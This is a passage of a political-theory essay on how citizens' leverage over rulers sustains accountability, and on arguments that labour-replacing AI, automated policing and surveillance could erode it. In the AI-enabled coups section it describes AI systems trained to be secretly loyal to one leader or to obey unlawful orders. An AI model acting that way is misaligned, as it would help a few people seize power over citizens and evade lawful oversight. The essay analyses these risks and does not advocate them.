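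### Why a passing threat can leave a lasting institution

An elite threatened by mass unrest can offer to share its income, but the poor know it will have no reason to keep sharing once the unrest ends. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining its award of the economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, calls this a commitment problem, because the elite would like to make a binding promise but nobody can hold them to it.

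Suppose, for example, that the poor can organise in three years out of ten and value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, and that the elite can give them at most 15 a year before taxes begin to damage the economy. In a year when the poor can organise, the choices are worth the following steady yearly incomes.

| Outcome | Poor majority | Elite |
|---|---|---|
| The elite share nothing | 40 | 60 |
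| The elite share 15, but only in years of threat | About 45.6 | About 54.4 |
| The poor revolt and half the economy is lost | 50 | 0 |
| The poor get the vote and receive 15 every year | 55 | 45 |

Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* mainly argues that the poor can use a temporary power to revolt to gain a lasting right to vote. Both sides would be better off if the elite could commit to sharing 15 every year, but the poor would reject the elite's promise and revolt. Extending the vote allows the elite to make that commitment because it gives the poor control over future taxes.

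A more constant threat of revolution can make reform less likely. If the poor in this example could organise in two years out of three, they would expect so many payments that the elite's promise would be worth more to them than a revolution, and the elite could keep power by paying each time. Acemoglu also considers a threat by the poor to revolt later if the elite break a promise, which makes somewhat more sharing credible but does not remove the problem.

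The elite can also choose repression. In the example, this is cheaper for them than democracy unless it costs more than about 40, or two-thirds of their income, in each year of threat. The more unequal a society is, the more the elite stand to lose from democracy and the more they will pay for repression. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges in the model only at intermediate levels of inequality, because the poor have too little to gain from revolt when inequality is low and the elite prefer repression when it is high. In practice, the cost of repression depends on whether soldiers and police will carry it out, so people who could never defeat an army may still have some leverage if its members might refuse to fire.

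Even a lasting right to vote may give people less power than it seems to. Acemoglu describes another model in which landowners can spend money on political influence. They respond to democracy by spending more, and in the basic version this exactly cancels the citizens' new advantage. They can do this because they are few, so each gets enough of the benefit to make contributing worthwhile. Real elites are unlikely to offset the vote exactly, but the model may help explain why the sums that AI companies and investors spend on elections matter.

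The commitment argument also leaves a question open, which Acemoglu himself raises. If an elite can break a promise to share income once a threat has passed, it can presumably take back the vote too. The most promising answer is that people find it easier to act together against losing the vote than against losing a payment.

### Agreeing on when to act

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem. Suppose a ruler can survive resistance from either of two groups of citizens but not from both. He takes 3 units from the first group, and each group loses 1 unit if it resists. The first group would gain by resisting if the second joined in. But the second would lose 1 unit protecting what belongs to others, and the ruler can make it even less willing by giving it part of what he took. It has a reason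 to help only if it thinks the ruler may take from it next and expects the first group to help it then.

North and Weingast describe how the English Crown rewrote the charters of many towns in the 1680s to keep out its opponents, the Whigs. Of the 104 members of Parliament these towns then returned, only one was a Whig. The Crown's supporters had little reason to object until James II turned on them too. Then they joined the Whigs, and he lost his throne. The settlement that followed set out what a king must not do, so that both groups would recognise a future violation before it affected them.

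Elections can serve the same purpose. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, notes that people receive different signals about how well a government is performing. One person's clinic closes while another's road gets repaired, so they may not agree on when to protest. But everybody knows when the next election is due and can see if the government cancels it or blatantly rigs it. In 2004, obvious fraud in Ukraine's presidential election brought huge crowds into the centre of Kyiv. The Supreme Court ordered another vote, and the opposition candidate won.

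This helps explain why a ruler might give up office peacefully, but it works much less well against abuses that are gradual or hard to see. Robodebt's victims each received a letter about a separate debt, and many thought that they alone had made a mistake. At no point could they all see at once that the government had broken a rule. An AI system that treats people differently in private could cause the same problem.

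### What happens when a state starts to tax people?

The history of parliaments cannot easily show that taxes make people demand accountability, because states that taxed heavily differed from other states in many ways. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studied an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where almost nobody had paid property tax. In 2016 the provincial government sent tax collectors door to door in a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent.

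The government also held public meetings and put out a box for anonymous evaluations of its work. About 21 per cent of people in taxed neighbourhoods attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation, compared with about 16 per cent in neighbourhoods without the campaign. The increase is substantial because taking part cost an average participant about a day's household income, and it did not appear to fade over the following months.

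Weigel thinks bargaining best explains the result. About a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly linked paying tax to better government, and one participant asked why people should pay when the roads were so bad. Weigel also points out that 86 per cent of the participants in taxed neighbourhoods had not paid, as one would expect if they were holding out for a better deal. But about 88 per cent of owners there had not paid, so this is weak evidence of bargaining. The 86 per cent figure does count against the idea that people took part because paying had made them feel entitled to a say. The campaign also convinced residents that the government was more capable, which may have made complaining seem more worthwhile.

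Laura Paler ran an experiment in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java, that changed only what people believed about public money. She randomly assigned 1,863 citizens to versions of an information campaign, some of which emphasised that the district's money came from taxes and others that it came from windfalls, such as oil revenue and grants. The tax version made people more likely to monitor the budget and take action against the incumbent government. But when people also received better information about spending, they cared about the misuse of windfalls too, so knowing that officials are wasting public money can also be a reason to hold them to account.

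Both experiments are good evidence that asking people for taxes, or reminding them of taxes, can make them more demanding. But the experiments measured what citizens did, so they don't show whether rulers gave citizens more power.

### Oil and democracy

Governments with large oil revenues need less tax money from their citizens, so they offer a test of what happens when citizens lose some of the leverage that paying taxes gives them. They are also the usual comparison for governments that might get their revenue from AI. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other differences. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending reduce demands for accountability, but also some that oil money pays for repression.

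Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparisons between countries are misleading. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much more than oil, and a badly run dictatorship may depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. So they followed individual countries over time, using records from as far back as 1800, and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian in the long run and might have made them slightly more democratic.

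Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined those data in 2014 and argued that the long period hid an important change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and prices rose. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth did make transitions to democracy less likely after that. This is a plausible way to reconcile the findings, because oil can free rulers from their citizens only if the rulers get the money. But it relies on a few decades of data and on countries concentrated in one region.

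The effects of oil wealth also vary widely between dictatorships. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI, quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of just over $8,000 a person in 1995–2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did when he inherited a rebellion.

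On that explanation, Omanis had leverage, and it got them clinics but not the power to question or replace the sultan. Rulers can respond to leverage with benefits instead of accountability. People who care only about improvement may accept that exchange, but on Kolodny's view they would still have a complaint.

The same essays cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example of a country that stayed democratic, and its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its citizens. However, only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, and the state still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in its army.

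### Does mass refusal work?

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns as successes, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attribute the difference largely to participation, an explanation close to the idea of leverage. Nonviolent campaigns attract larger and more varied groups of people, so they can disrupt more of the economy, and soldiers are more reluctant to shoot at crowds that may include their relatives.

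Chenoweth later popularised the 3.5 per cent rule, the observation that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. In 2020 she identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. Bahrain's protest movement was very large for the country's size, but the government had recruited many of its security forces abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more. A ruler who can use foreigners to suppress protest has much less to fear if his subjects refuse to obey.

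Nonviolent revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of those that began after 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. Chenoweth suggested that governments had learned how to respond and that movements relied too heavily on street demonstrations, which can harm a government less than strikes do.

Other researchers doubt that the successful campaigns were as peaceful as the categories imply. In 2018 Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied about a hundred non-democracies and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. Many movements that others classify as nonviolent included crowds that threw stones or burned police stations. This evidence casts doubt on the advice to stay peaceful, but less on the importance of leverage, since riots also put pressure on rulers.

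It is harder to rule out that the campaigns succeeded because the governments were already weak, since people are more likely to join a protest when they think a regime is about to fall. The figures show that mass refusal often accompanies the removal of rulers, but they probably overstate how often it would remove a secure one.

### Rival explanations

#### Ideas and norms

Perhaps people in power accept removal because they believe they should. Acemoglu rejects the view that societies become democratic as they become more enlightened, arguing that most transitions took place amid conflict and that this view cannot explain why democracy arose where and when it did. His criticism is fair, but beliefs can matter even if societies do not steadily become more enlightened. The German officials who refused to work for Kapp thought he had no right to give them orders, and without some such belief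 they would have had no reason to risk refusing.

Norms probably explain most everyday compliance. A minister who answers a question in parliament rarely does so out of fear of a revolution. Leverage still has a large role as a backstop when someone powerful stops caring about the norms, but it works only if the people who could stop her care enough to act.

#### Divisions within elites

Members of an elite may want elections so that they can control one another. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016), by Chris Bidner and others, shows that elections can emerge as the best way for rival elites to share power, even if citizens pose no threat of rebellion and no redistribution is at stake. Acemoglu describes a theory by Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico in which some of the elite favour a wider franchise because it reduces the need to win over small groups of voters with favours.

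These theories can explain competitive elections, and even some extensions of the vote, without ordinary people having any leverage. They explain less convincingly why elites gave the vote to poor men who were likely to tax them. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested whether the threat of revolution led European governments to extend the vote. They measured the threat by unrest in neighbouring countries, which could frighten a government without being caused by its own politics, and found that it made extensions more likely. Acemoglu treats the evidence as supportive but incomplete. News of a foreign revolution can also spread democratic ideas, so the test does not fully separate the effect of fear from that of persuasion.

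Elite rivalry also produces a narrow sort of accountability. If a president respects elections only because other generals or billionaires would turn on him, he answers mainly to them.

#### Reforms that nobody forced

Some reforms benefit the people who grant them. Acemoglu mentions a theory by Oded Galor and Omer Moav that industrialists supported wider political rights because they profited from an educated workforce. On this theory, the industrialists depended on workers' skills, which gave them a reason to support reform even without a threat.

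Other reforms came about by accident. Daniel Treisman reviewed about two hundred episodes of democratisation since 1800 and concluded that in roughly two-thirds of them incumbents brought democracy about by mistake rather than by choice, for example by calling an election they expected to win or starting a war they then lost. This seriously weakens the idea that elites extend the vote as a calculated commitment. It does less to weaken the broader claim that leverage drives reform, because a ruler's mistake usually leads to democracy only if somebody is able to take advantage of it.

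Women's suffrage is the hardest case to explain by leverage. Adam Przeworski examined suffrage extensions around the world and found that poorer men usually gained the vote under the threat of unrest, while women mostly gained it because parties calculated that they would win women's support. Women could have withheld their work and taxes, but in most countries they did not have to do so on a large scale. In Switzerland, male voters decided whether women could vote in national elections. They rejected the change by two to one in 1959 and accepted it by a similar margin in 1971. The men of the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused women a vote in cantonal affairs until the federal court overruled them in 1990.

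## The argument that AI ends rulers' dependence on citizens

Even the governments that extended the vote without being forced to still needed their citizens' work and taxes. No government has yet been able to do without its people. Several writers argue that AI could make this possible, and that rulers would then stop answering to the people they rule. Their argument has four premises:

1. Accountability lasts largely because the powerful need the people under them.
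2. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that does a job more cheaply or better than people, will end that need in the economy.
3. AI will also end it in administration, policing and war.
4. Nothing else will do what that need has done.

If all these premises are true, a ruler who ignores an election or a court ruling will have little to fear, and accountability will decay. Historical evidence gives substantial but incomplete support to the claim that rulers' need for citizens has sustained accountability. The other premises are forecasts. Evidence from 2026 can show whether events are moving in the predicted direction, but not how far they will go.

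### Slow decay or deliberate seizure

Ben Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) contains an early version of the argument. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common among them for only about two hundred. Garfinkel uses Acemoglu and Robinson's work to explain the change. Voters in a farming society may want to divide up the landowners' estates, and land is fairly easy to divide. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gain from the schools voters want, because they need skilled workers. And they have more to fear if they refuse reform, since crowds gather easily in cities, mass armies arm ordinary men, and a stoppage at one firm can halt many others.

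Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes and refusals to serve would hurt nobody, and machines could put down protests. The elite would also have more to lose from democracy, because a large class of people living on welfare payments would have good reason to vote for radical redistribution. Garfinkel suggests that democracy may flourish only in a "valley" between industrialisation and automation. He expects democracy to decline over centuries, and gives about an 80% chance, under certain conditions, that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now. One reader replied that Garfinkel should stay closer to 50% until somebody had counted how often two-century trends last. Garfinkel welcomed the suggestion and admits that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm.

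Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus more on what people receive from the powerful. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that states build schools, roads and fair courts partly because educated and secure people earn more and pay more tax. Companies give skilled staff good pay and perks for similar reasons. Once AI brings in the revenue, they argue, spending on people will no longer bring a return, and the powerful will gradually stop spending on them. They think a strong democracy might escape this outcome but expect that autocracies will not.

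In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep institutions working for them both explicitly, by voting or boycotting companies, and implicitly, because economies and states need human work and judgment. They think people underrate the implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. On their account, people could lose this influence without anyone plotting against them. A company replaces its staff because its competitors are doing so, and a ministry automates because rival states might otherwise get ahead. The effects then spread from the economy to politics, since a company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying for more of it.

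Kulveit and colleagues also warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could backfire. People could still afford to live, but the state would have leverage over them instead of the other way round.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about people deliberately taking power. They describe how a head of state, a general or an AI company's executive could use AI to do work that plotters have always needed supporters to do. AI systems might obey one leader regardless of the law, or be trained to be secretly loyal to someone. Or a small group might have sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

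Weingast and Fearon argue that citizens can act together when they all see a ruler cross a known line. A coup visibly crosses one, but a gradual loss of accountability may never give citizens a clear occasion to act. It can also make a coup easier, because a ministry that has replaced most of its officials with AI to save money has few left who could refuse an unlawful order.

### Is advanced AI like oil?

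Drago and Laine think that very capable AI would be more like oil than like the plough or the steam engine, because it takes a great deal of capital to develop, a few companies and states control it, and it can bring in money without much labour. Economists usually treat AI as a tool that, like the plough and the steam engine, makes people more productive. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied about 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. By this measure the United States is far from being an AI version of Saudi Arabia, since income taxes on individuals and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024.

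The comparison with oil states understates the danger in some ways. The ruler of an oil state still needs people to staff his ministries and guard his palace, but sufficiently capable AI and robots could do those jobs. Oil also runs out, so a government such as Saudi Arabia's has a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them, while a government that relied on AI would have no comparable reason.

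In other ways, the comparison with oil states overstates how far AI would free rulers from depending on citizens. Many oil states own their oil, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered democracy mainly after governments had taken control of the industry, so it matters who gets the money. A government that lived on taxes from three AI companies would depend heavily on them, and their executives could bargain with it much as English taxpayers once bargained with the Crown. It would still be accountable, but to far fewer people. Most countries have no leading AI company, so their governments could lose the taxes of displaced workers without gaining AI revenue to replace them.

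Oil is also easy to sell abroad, while businesses that use AI ultimately sell much of what they make to ordinary people. Consumer spending accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and people without wages could not sustain it. Drago and Laine reply that the owners of AI, land and energy could trade among themselves and spend the proceeds on their own projects. This could happen, but it would require an economy very unlike the present one.

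Oil states also treat their people so differently that oil revenue alone cannot determine that treatment. But even the government of Norway, the most encouraging example, has always depended on its citizens.

### When would a revolt still pay?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor gain from a revolution only if the elite's share of income, θ, is greater than the share of the economy that the revolution would destroy, μ. If θ is 0.5 and μ is 0.3, the poor have 50 of every 100 units of income and would have 70 after a revolution, so their threat to revolt is credible. If automation then raised θ to 0.9 and μ to 0.95, the poor would have only 10 units, but a revolution would leave them with 5, so the elite would be safer than before even though society would be far more unequal.

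The poor's loss of income to automation would, by itself, make revolt more tempting. If θ had risen to 0.9 while μ stayed at 0.3, a revolution would give the poor seven times what they had. The elite become safe only if μ also rises above 0.9, most likely through surveillance that keeps people from organising and machines that can defeat them if they do.

Automation might even lower μ in some ways. Garfinkel observes that redistribution could be less disruptive in an automated economy, because taxing the owners would not discourage anyone from working. He uses this to explain why the elite would fear democracy more. But a revolution would also destroy less if the new government could take over the machines and keep them running. So the argument that accountability will decay depends more on how AI affects police forces and armies than on how it affects jobs.

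The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", he said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Today most people who might block a road in protest have to go to work. If 30 or 40 per cent of them had no job, plenty of time and AI systems to help them organise, Duvenaud thinks no state could tolerate as much protest as democracies do now. Governments would also have lost the need to get people to work as a practical reason to let them move about freely.

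Wiblin said this sounds contradictory, since people would be losing their freedom because they had become so good at making trouble. Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. People can become better at making trouble and still lose their freedom if a government can repress them with little effort. Protesters who block a road have leverage only if the government needs what travels along it or cannot clear them away.

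### Fewer people who can refuse

According to Kulveit and colleagues, the people in a state's security forces restrain it in two ways. If the government harms the communities its soldiers and police come from, those forces may turn on it or stand aside while others do. Individual members can also refuse particular orders. Both restraints weaken as machines take over their work.

An order could be much more likely to succeed if it needed fewer people to carry it out. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders officials to throw out the result. The order needs 50 officials to take part, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 obey is about 0.5 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only three officials, the chance that all of them obey is 73 per cent, even though each official is no more willing to break the law.

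The example relies on the officials deciding independently, but real officials watch each other, share the same training and loyalties, and fear being the only one to refuse. Suppose half the time the president looks so certain to win that everyone obeys, and the other half each official obeys with probability 0.8. Each official still obeys nine times out of ten on average, but reducing their number now matters much less.

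| How officials decide | Chance that all 50 obey | Chance that all 3 obey |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 0.5% | 73% |
| Everyone obeys half the time; otherwise each decides independently | 50% | 76% |
| All do the same thing | 90% | 90% |

The example also assumes that the order fails if a single official refuses. When Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the Beijing protesters, his superiors found other officers who would. If the president's plan could succeed despite up to ten refusals out of 50, it would do so about 99 per cent of the time, even if the officials decided independently. Needing many people's cooperation protects the public mainly where those people hold posts that nobody else can quickly fill.

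Replacing 50 officials with 50 copies of one AI model would reduce the number of independent decisions to about one. The copies would tend to all obey or all refuse, depending largely on who had trained and instructed them.

### Do employers still need workers?

American figures for 2026 slightly support the premise about the economy. Workers received 52.9 per cent of economic output in the second quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), which relays a report in Fortune, puts the average for the decade so far at about 55.6 per cent. Statisticians revise these figures. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* put the first-quarter share at 54.1 per cent in May, and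 Daily Sabah's later report put it at 53.7 per cent.

The labour share has been falling for decades, though, and most of that fall came before AI could do much office work. Daily Sabah mentions weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and treats AI only as a possible recent cause. Joseph McCartin, a labour historian interviewed by Talking Points Memo, also blames workers' loss of power. If he is right, the share fell partly because American workers were losing leverage long before machines could replace them.

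Employment figures are just as hard to interpret. Employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, and only 29,000 in September 2026, UA.News reports. Automation may be part of the reason. But employers have also had fewer people to hire, because the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by more than a million since January 2025 as the government has tightened immigration policy. Unemployment in September was 4.2 per cent. Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs while businesses adopt it, but they also expect it to create new ones. That displacement would hurt millions of people, but most employers would still need staff.

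None of this refutes the forecast, which requires only that hiring a person will one day cost more than using a machine for nearly everything. That could be true in 2050 even if everyone has a job in 2026. Since today's figures cannot count against the forecast, they cannot do much to confirm it either. The timing also matters, because citizens' loss of leverage over ten years would call for a very different response from a loss over two hundred.

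Workers could also lose leverage before they lose their jobs. Suppose an insurer employs a thousand claims handlers because customers prefer dealing with people, but could switch to an AI system within a day. A strike by the handlers would achieve very little, even though they all still have work. Employment statistics would not show this loss of leverage, so a low unemployment rate is weaker evidence of workers' leverage than it seems.

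#### Work that only people can do

Past machines mostly took over narrow tasks and left people to do something harder. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because it can increasingly decide what to calculate as well. Economists often answer that even if AI were better at everything, people could still find work as long as there was not enough AI to do everything. Duvenaud accepts that people may always have some kind of job, but he thinks businesses will keep them out of the most important processes because people are slow and unreliable compared with machines.

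Customers may also want a human to teach their children or nurse their parents. Drago and Laine reply that the demand for human teachers will survive but that nobody powerful will have a reason to fund the schools. This reply assumes that powerful people will no longer depend on citizens, which is what Drago and Laine need to prove. In a working democracy, parents can vote for schools, and politicians who want to keep their jobs have a reason to fund them.

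A better reply is that a strike gives people leverage over a ruler only if it hurts the ruler or someone he depends on. If the remaining jobs are mainly caring for and entertaining other ordinary people, a strike by those workers would not hurt the powerful very much.

#### Would ownership protect people?

Wiblin also raised the objection that if people own all the AI systems, they will receive the profits and be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power, but their successors became figureheads. He fears that people who own an economy they neither run nor understand would be in a similarly weak position.

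Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument that people would eventually lose a modest income, and his examples suggest that they might keep it. Aristocrats and kings lost most of their power, but many kept their houses and lived very comfortably. A citizen with a few shares in an AI company would have almost no say in it, however. The shares would pay her only while a state enforced her right to the income, so they could not easily protect her against that state.

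### Soldiers, police and officials

Military automation has advanced far in the war in Ukraine, but it still leaves much of the work to people. By 2025 both armies were using drones in enormous numbers. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots. But people steered most of these machines from a distance, and others repaired, armed and supplied them. Some drones can follow a target on their own if the enemy jams their radio link, but an operator has usually chosen the target first.

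Ukraine and Russia both still needed large numbers of soldiers. Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024. Russia called up about 300,000 reservists in 2022, and hundreds of thousands of men left the country. Russia has since relied heavily on volunteers and paid them large signing bonuses. Russian men had some leverage, but it brought the volunteers only money and no say in the war.

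A ruler who only wants to stay in power needs much less than this. He has to stop his own citizens from organising and disperse those who do, rather than defeat another army. A few thousand loyal people with good surveillance and remotely operated weapons might be enough. Remote operators can refuse orders, as infantrymen can, but there are fewer of them, and an operator watching a screen in another city may be less reluctant to shoot than a soldier whose relatives could be among the protesters. So automation could weaken resistance at home well before any country can fight a war without soldiers.

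Administration is easier to automate than fighting, because much of it consists of applying rules to records. Before Australia introduced Robodebt, an automated system for recovering welfare debts, officials examined about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year by hand. At its height, the system started about that many cases a week. Some staff told their superiors that the method was wrong, but the scheme no longer depended on officials to calculate each debt, so they could not stop it by refusing to do the calculations. The software was primitive and took over only one narrow task, and thousands of people still worked in the department.

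Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to draft statutes and help interpret them. Laws could then become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI. This would make the law harder to challenge, even if every court stayed open. It remains a prediction, since judges and legislators in democracies still make the legally binding decisions.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can help a government control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gathered news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest there between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands, and threats such as calls for a boycott. It matched these episodes to government contracts for facial recognition in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province.

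Local police and other security agencies responded to unrest by buying more facial recognition in the following quarter, evidently believing that it worked. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much something typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation.

It is harder to find out whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Unrest leads to purchases, so the places with the most facial recognition also tend to have had the most unrest, and a simple comparison would make the technology seem to have no effect or even to increase unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which officials cannot control. On a day when people protest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain help determine whether unrest also breaks out in a particular place. The researchers tested whether weather that usually favours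 unrest had less effect where security agencies had already built up a stock of facial recognition.

A stock one standard deviation larger did reduce the effect of such weather, by about a quarter. Where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the same increase in the combined stock reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought also made no clear difference. This last result counts against the explanation that prefectures with modern technology were better governed and their residents had less to protest about.

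Facial recognition may not explain the whole effect, because officials controlled the purchases, though not the weather, and agencies that bought the technology may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. The one-quarter reduction is only weakly statistically significant in some versions of the analysis, though the result for AI combined with cameras is firmer. The study covers local unrest, so it provides little evidence on whether facial recognition could stop a national uprising. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

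Their findings on staffing may matter just as much to the argument about dependence. Local police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs rather than patrols. The Chinese state still employs a vast number of police, but in these places it responded to dissent with more technology and fewer new officers who could refuse an order.

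Other governments can buy the same tools. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) finds that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other states to import it, and especially likely to buy from China after unrest at home. Dissent can therefore prompt a government to buy the means of suppressing it, whereas Oman's sultan, facing a rebellion half a century ago, had to offer his people clinics. The purchases tend to coincide with a wider decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions, but this does not show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that has decided to crack down may buy cameras and weaken the courts for the same reason.

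### Could anything replace leverage?

Citizens who lost their leverage would not automatically lose the vote. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians work hard to win their votes. People who live on disability payments can vote even if they contribute little in taxes. These examples show that accountability does not have to depend on each person's usefulness. Elections and courts, once established, protect people who could not have won those protections for themselves.

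But pensioners and disabled people live among millions of others whom the state does need, and who expect to grow old and may fall ill. A government that cancelled pensioners' votes would face opposition from their working children. The premise that nothing will replace leverage is about a society in which hardly anyone has leverage, and we can't learn from any existing group how such a society would treat its members. Kulveit and colleagues think that elections might continue but matter less, as politicians came to rely on AI for advice and for drafting and implementing laws.

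Divisions within the elite are a more promising substitute, since the heads of rival AI companies, like rival generals, may prefer elections to being ruled by one another. This would protect citizens only partly, because the rivals might still agree to lower their own taxes. The protection would also end if one rival gained a decisive advantage, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about exclusive access to the best AI systems.

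Rivalry can also work against citizens. Duvenaud expects them to lose influence through competition between countries, rather than through one party seizing power and keeping it. He thinks whichever party governs will be forced to reduce its citizens' influence, because a state that lets them slow down its economy or its army will fall behind. But democracies have often chosen to give up some efficiency without collapsing, for instance when they limited working hours. How much competition will force on governments depends on how close their rivals are and whether they can reach agreements with them, and no one can predict either with confidence.

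Norms might also outlast the conditions that produced them. Garfinkel mentions witch-hunting, which spread through early modern Europe and had nearly disappeared by the early eighteenth century. He also mentions Christianity and Islam, which have survived for many centuries in societies very different from those in which they began. If people come to regard democracy as they regard their religion, they may keep it long after it has stopped being useful to the powerful.

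But a norm restrains a ruler only if people can act on it. The German officials who defied Kapp could stop him only because he could not govern without them. A judge in an automated state could be just as sure that a ruler had no right to give orders, but the effect of her ruling would depend on who controlled the machines meant to carry it out.

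## Whether accountability without leverage still tempers inequality

Suppose a country's courts, elections and public hearings carry on as before, but its citizens can no longer punish a ruler who ignores them. A tribunal finds that an AI system wrongly stopped Ana's disability payments, and the minister restores them. The president loses an election and leaves office, although he commands machines that could have kept him in power. Ana gets the same money, hearings and votes as she would in a country where workers could still strike and soldiers could still refuse orders. The two countries differ only in what would have happened if the minister or the president had refused.

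If accountability matters only because it leads to good decisions, this difference is just a risk, and anyone who thinks refusal is unlikely can mostly ignore it. But on Kolodny's view, Ana also has a claim not to be inferior to the people who make the decisions, and it is less clear whether that claim is met when they follow rules they could break without consequence.

### The argument that it does not

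The negative argument has two premises:

1. Accountability tempers a superior's power only if the superior cannot end that accountability at will, meaning without anyone's agreement and without paying a serious price.
2. If neither the subjects nor anyone who would act for them has leverage, the superior can end it at will.
3. Without leverage, therefore, accountability does not temper the superior's power.

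The main support for the first premise is the republican case of the kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that slaveholders usually had almost complete control over the people they enslaved, but some used it gently. According to Pettit, the Romans thought a slave unfree however much latitude his master gave him. Boccacci (2023) treats this as the case that exemplifies the disagreement between republicans and liberals about freedom. Anyone who equates freedom with an absence of interference must say that the kindly master's slave is free as long as the kindness lasts. Pettit's modern version is an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time, so that she speaks freely but with his permission.

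Republican political theorists use the example of a kindly master to make a point about freedom, but it extends easily to accountability. Suppose such a master lets his slaves elect a committee that can question him and overturn his orders. He has obeyed it for twenty years, but he could dissolve it tomorrow and no court or neighbour would object. The slaves are much better off than most, but they are still slaves, because the committee overturns his orders only when he lets it. If a president could ignore every court and election without consequence, those institutions would be in the same position as the committee.

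Waldron quotes James Madison, who expected members of the House of Representatives to be "compelled to anticipate the moment when their power is to cease". Nothing would compel this president to do so, because he would leave on the appointed day only if he chose to.

Kolodny would object that the argument depends too much on what a ruler could do. He calls republicans "possibilists" and says people concerned about inferiority care about "what happens right here, in the actual world". Pettit replies by distinguishing two possibilities. One is that somebody will someday gain power over you, which should worry you only as far as it is likely. The other is that somebody who already exists can interfere with you whenever he likes, in which case he has power over you now. The president has the machines and knows that they obey him, so he already has that power. Kolodny accepts, in a passage Pettit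 quotes, that one person's power over another depends on what she can do as well as on what she does.

This defence shows that the president has the power, but not that the power is objectionable. Kolodny holds that tempering factors can make even great power unobjectionable. If he is right, a defender of the president can admit that the president could end his own accountability at any time, but deny that this already makes him Ana's superior.

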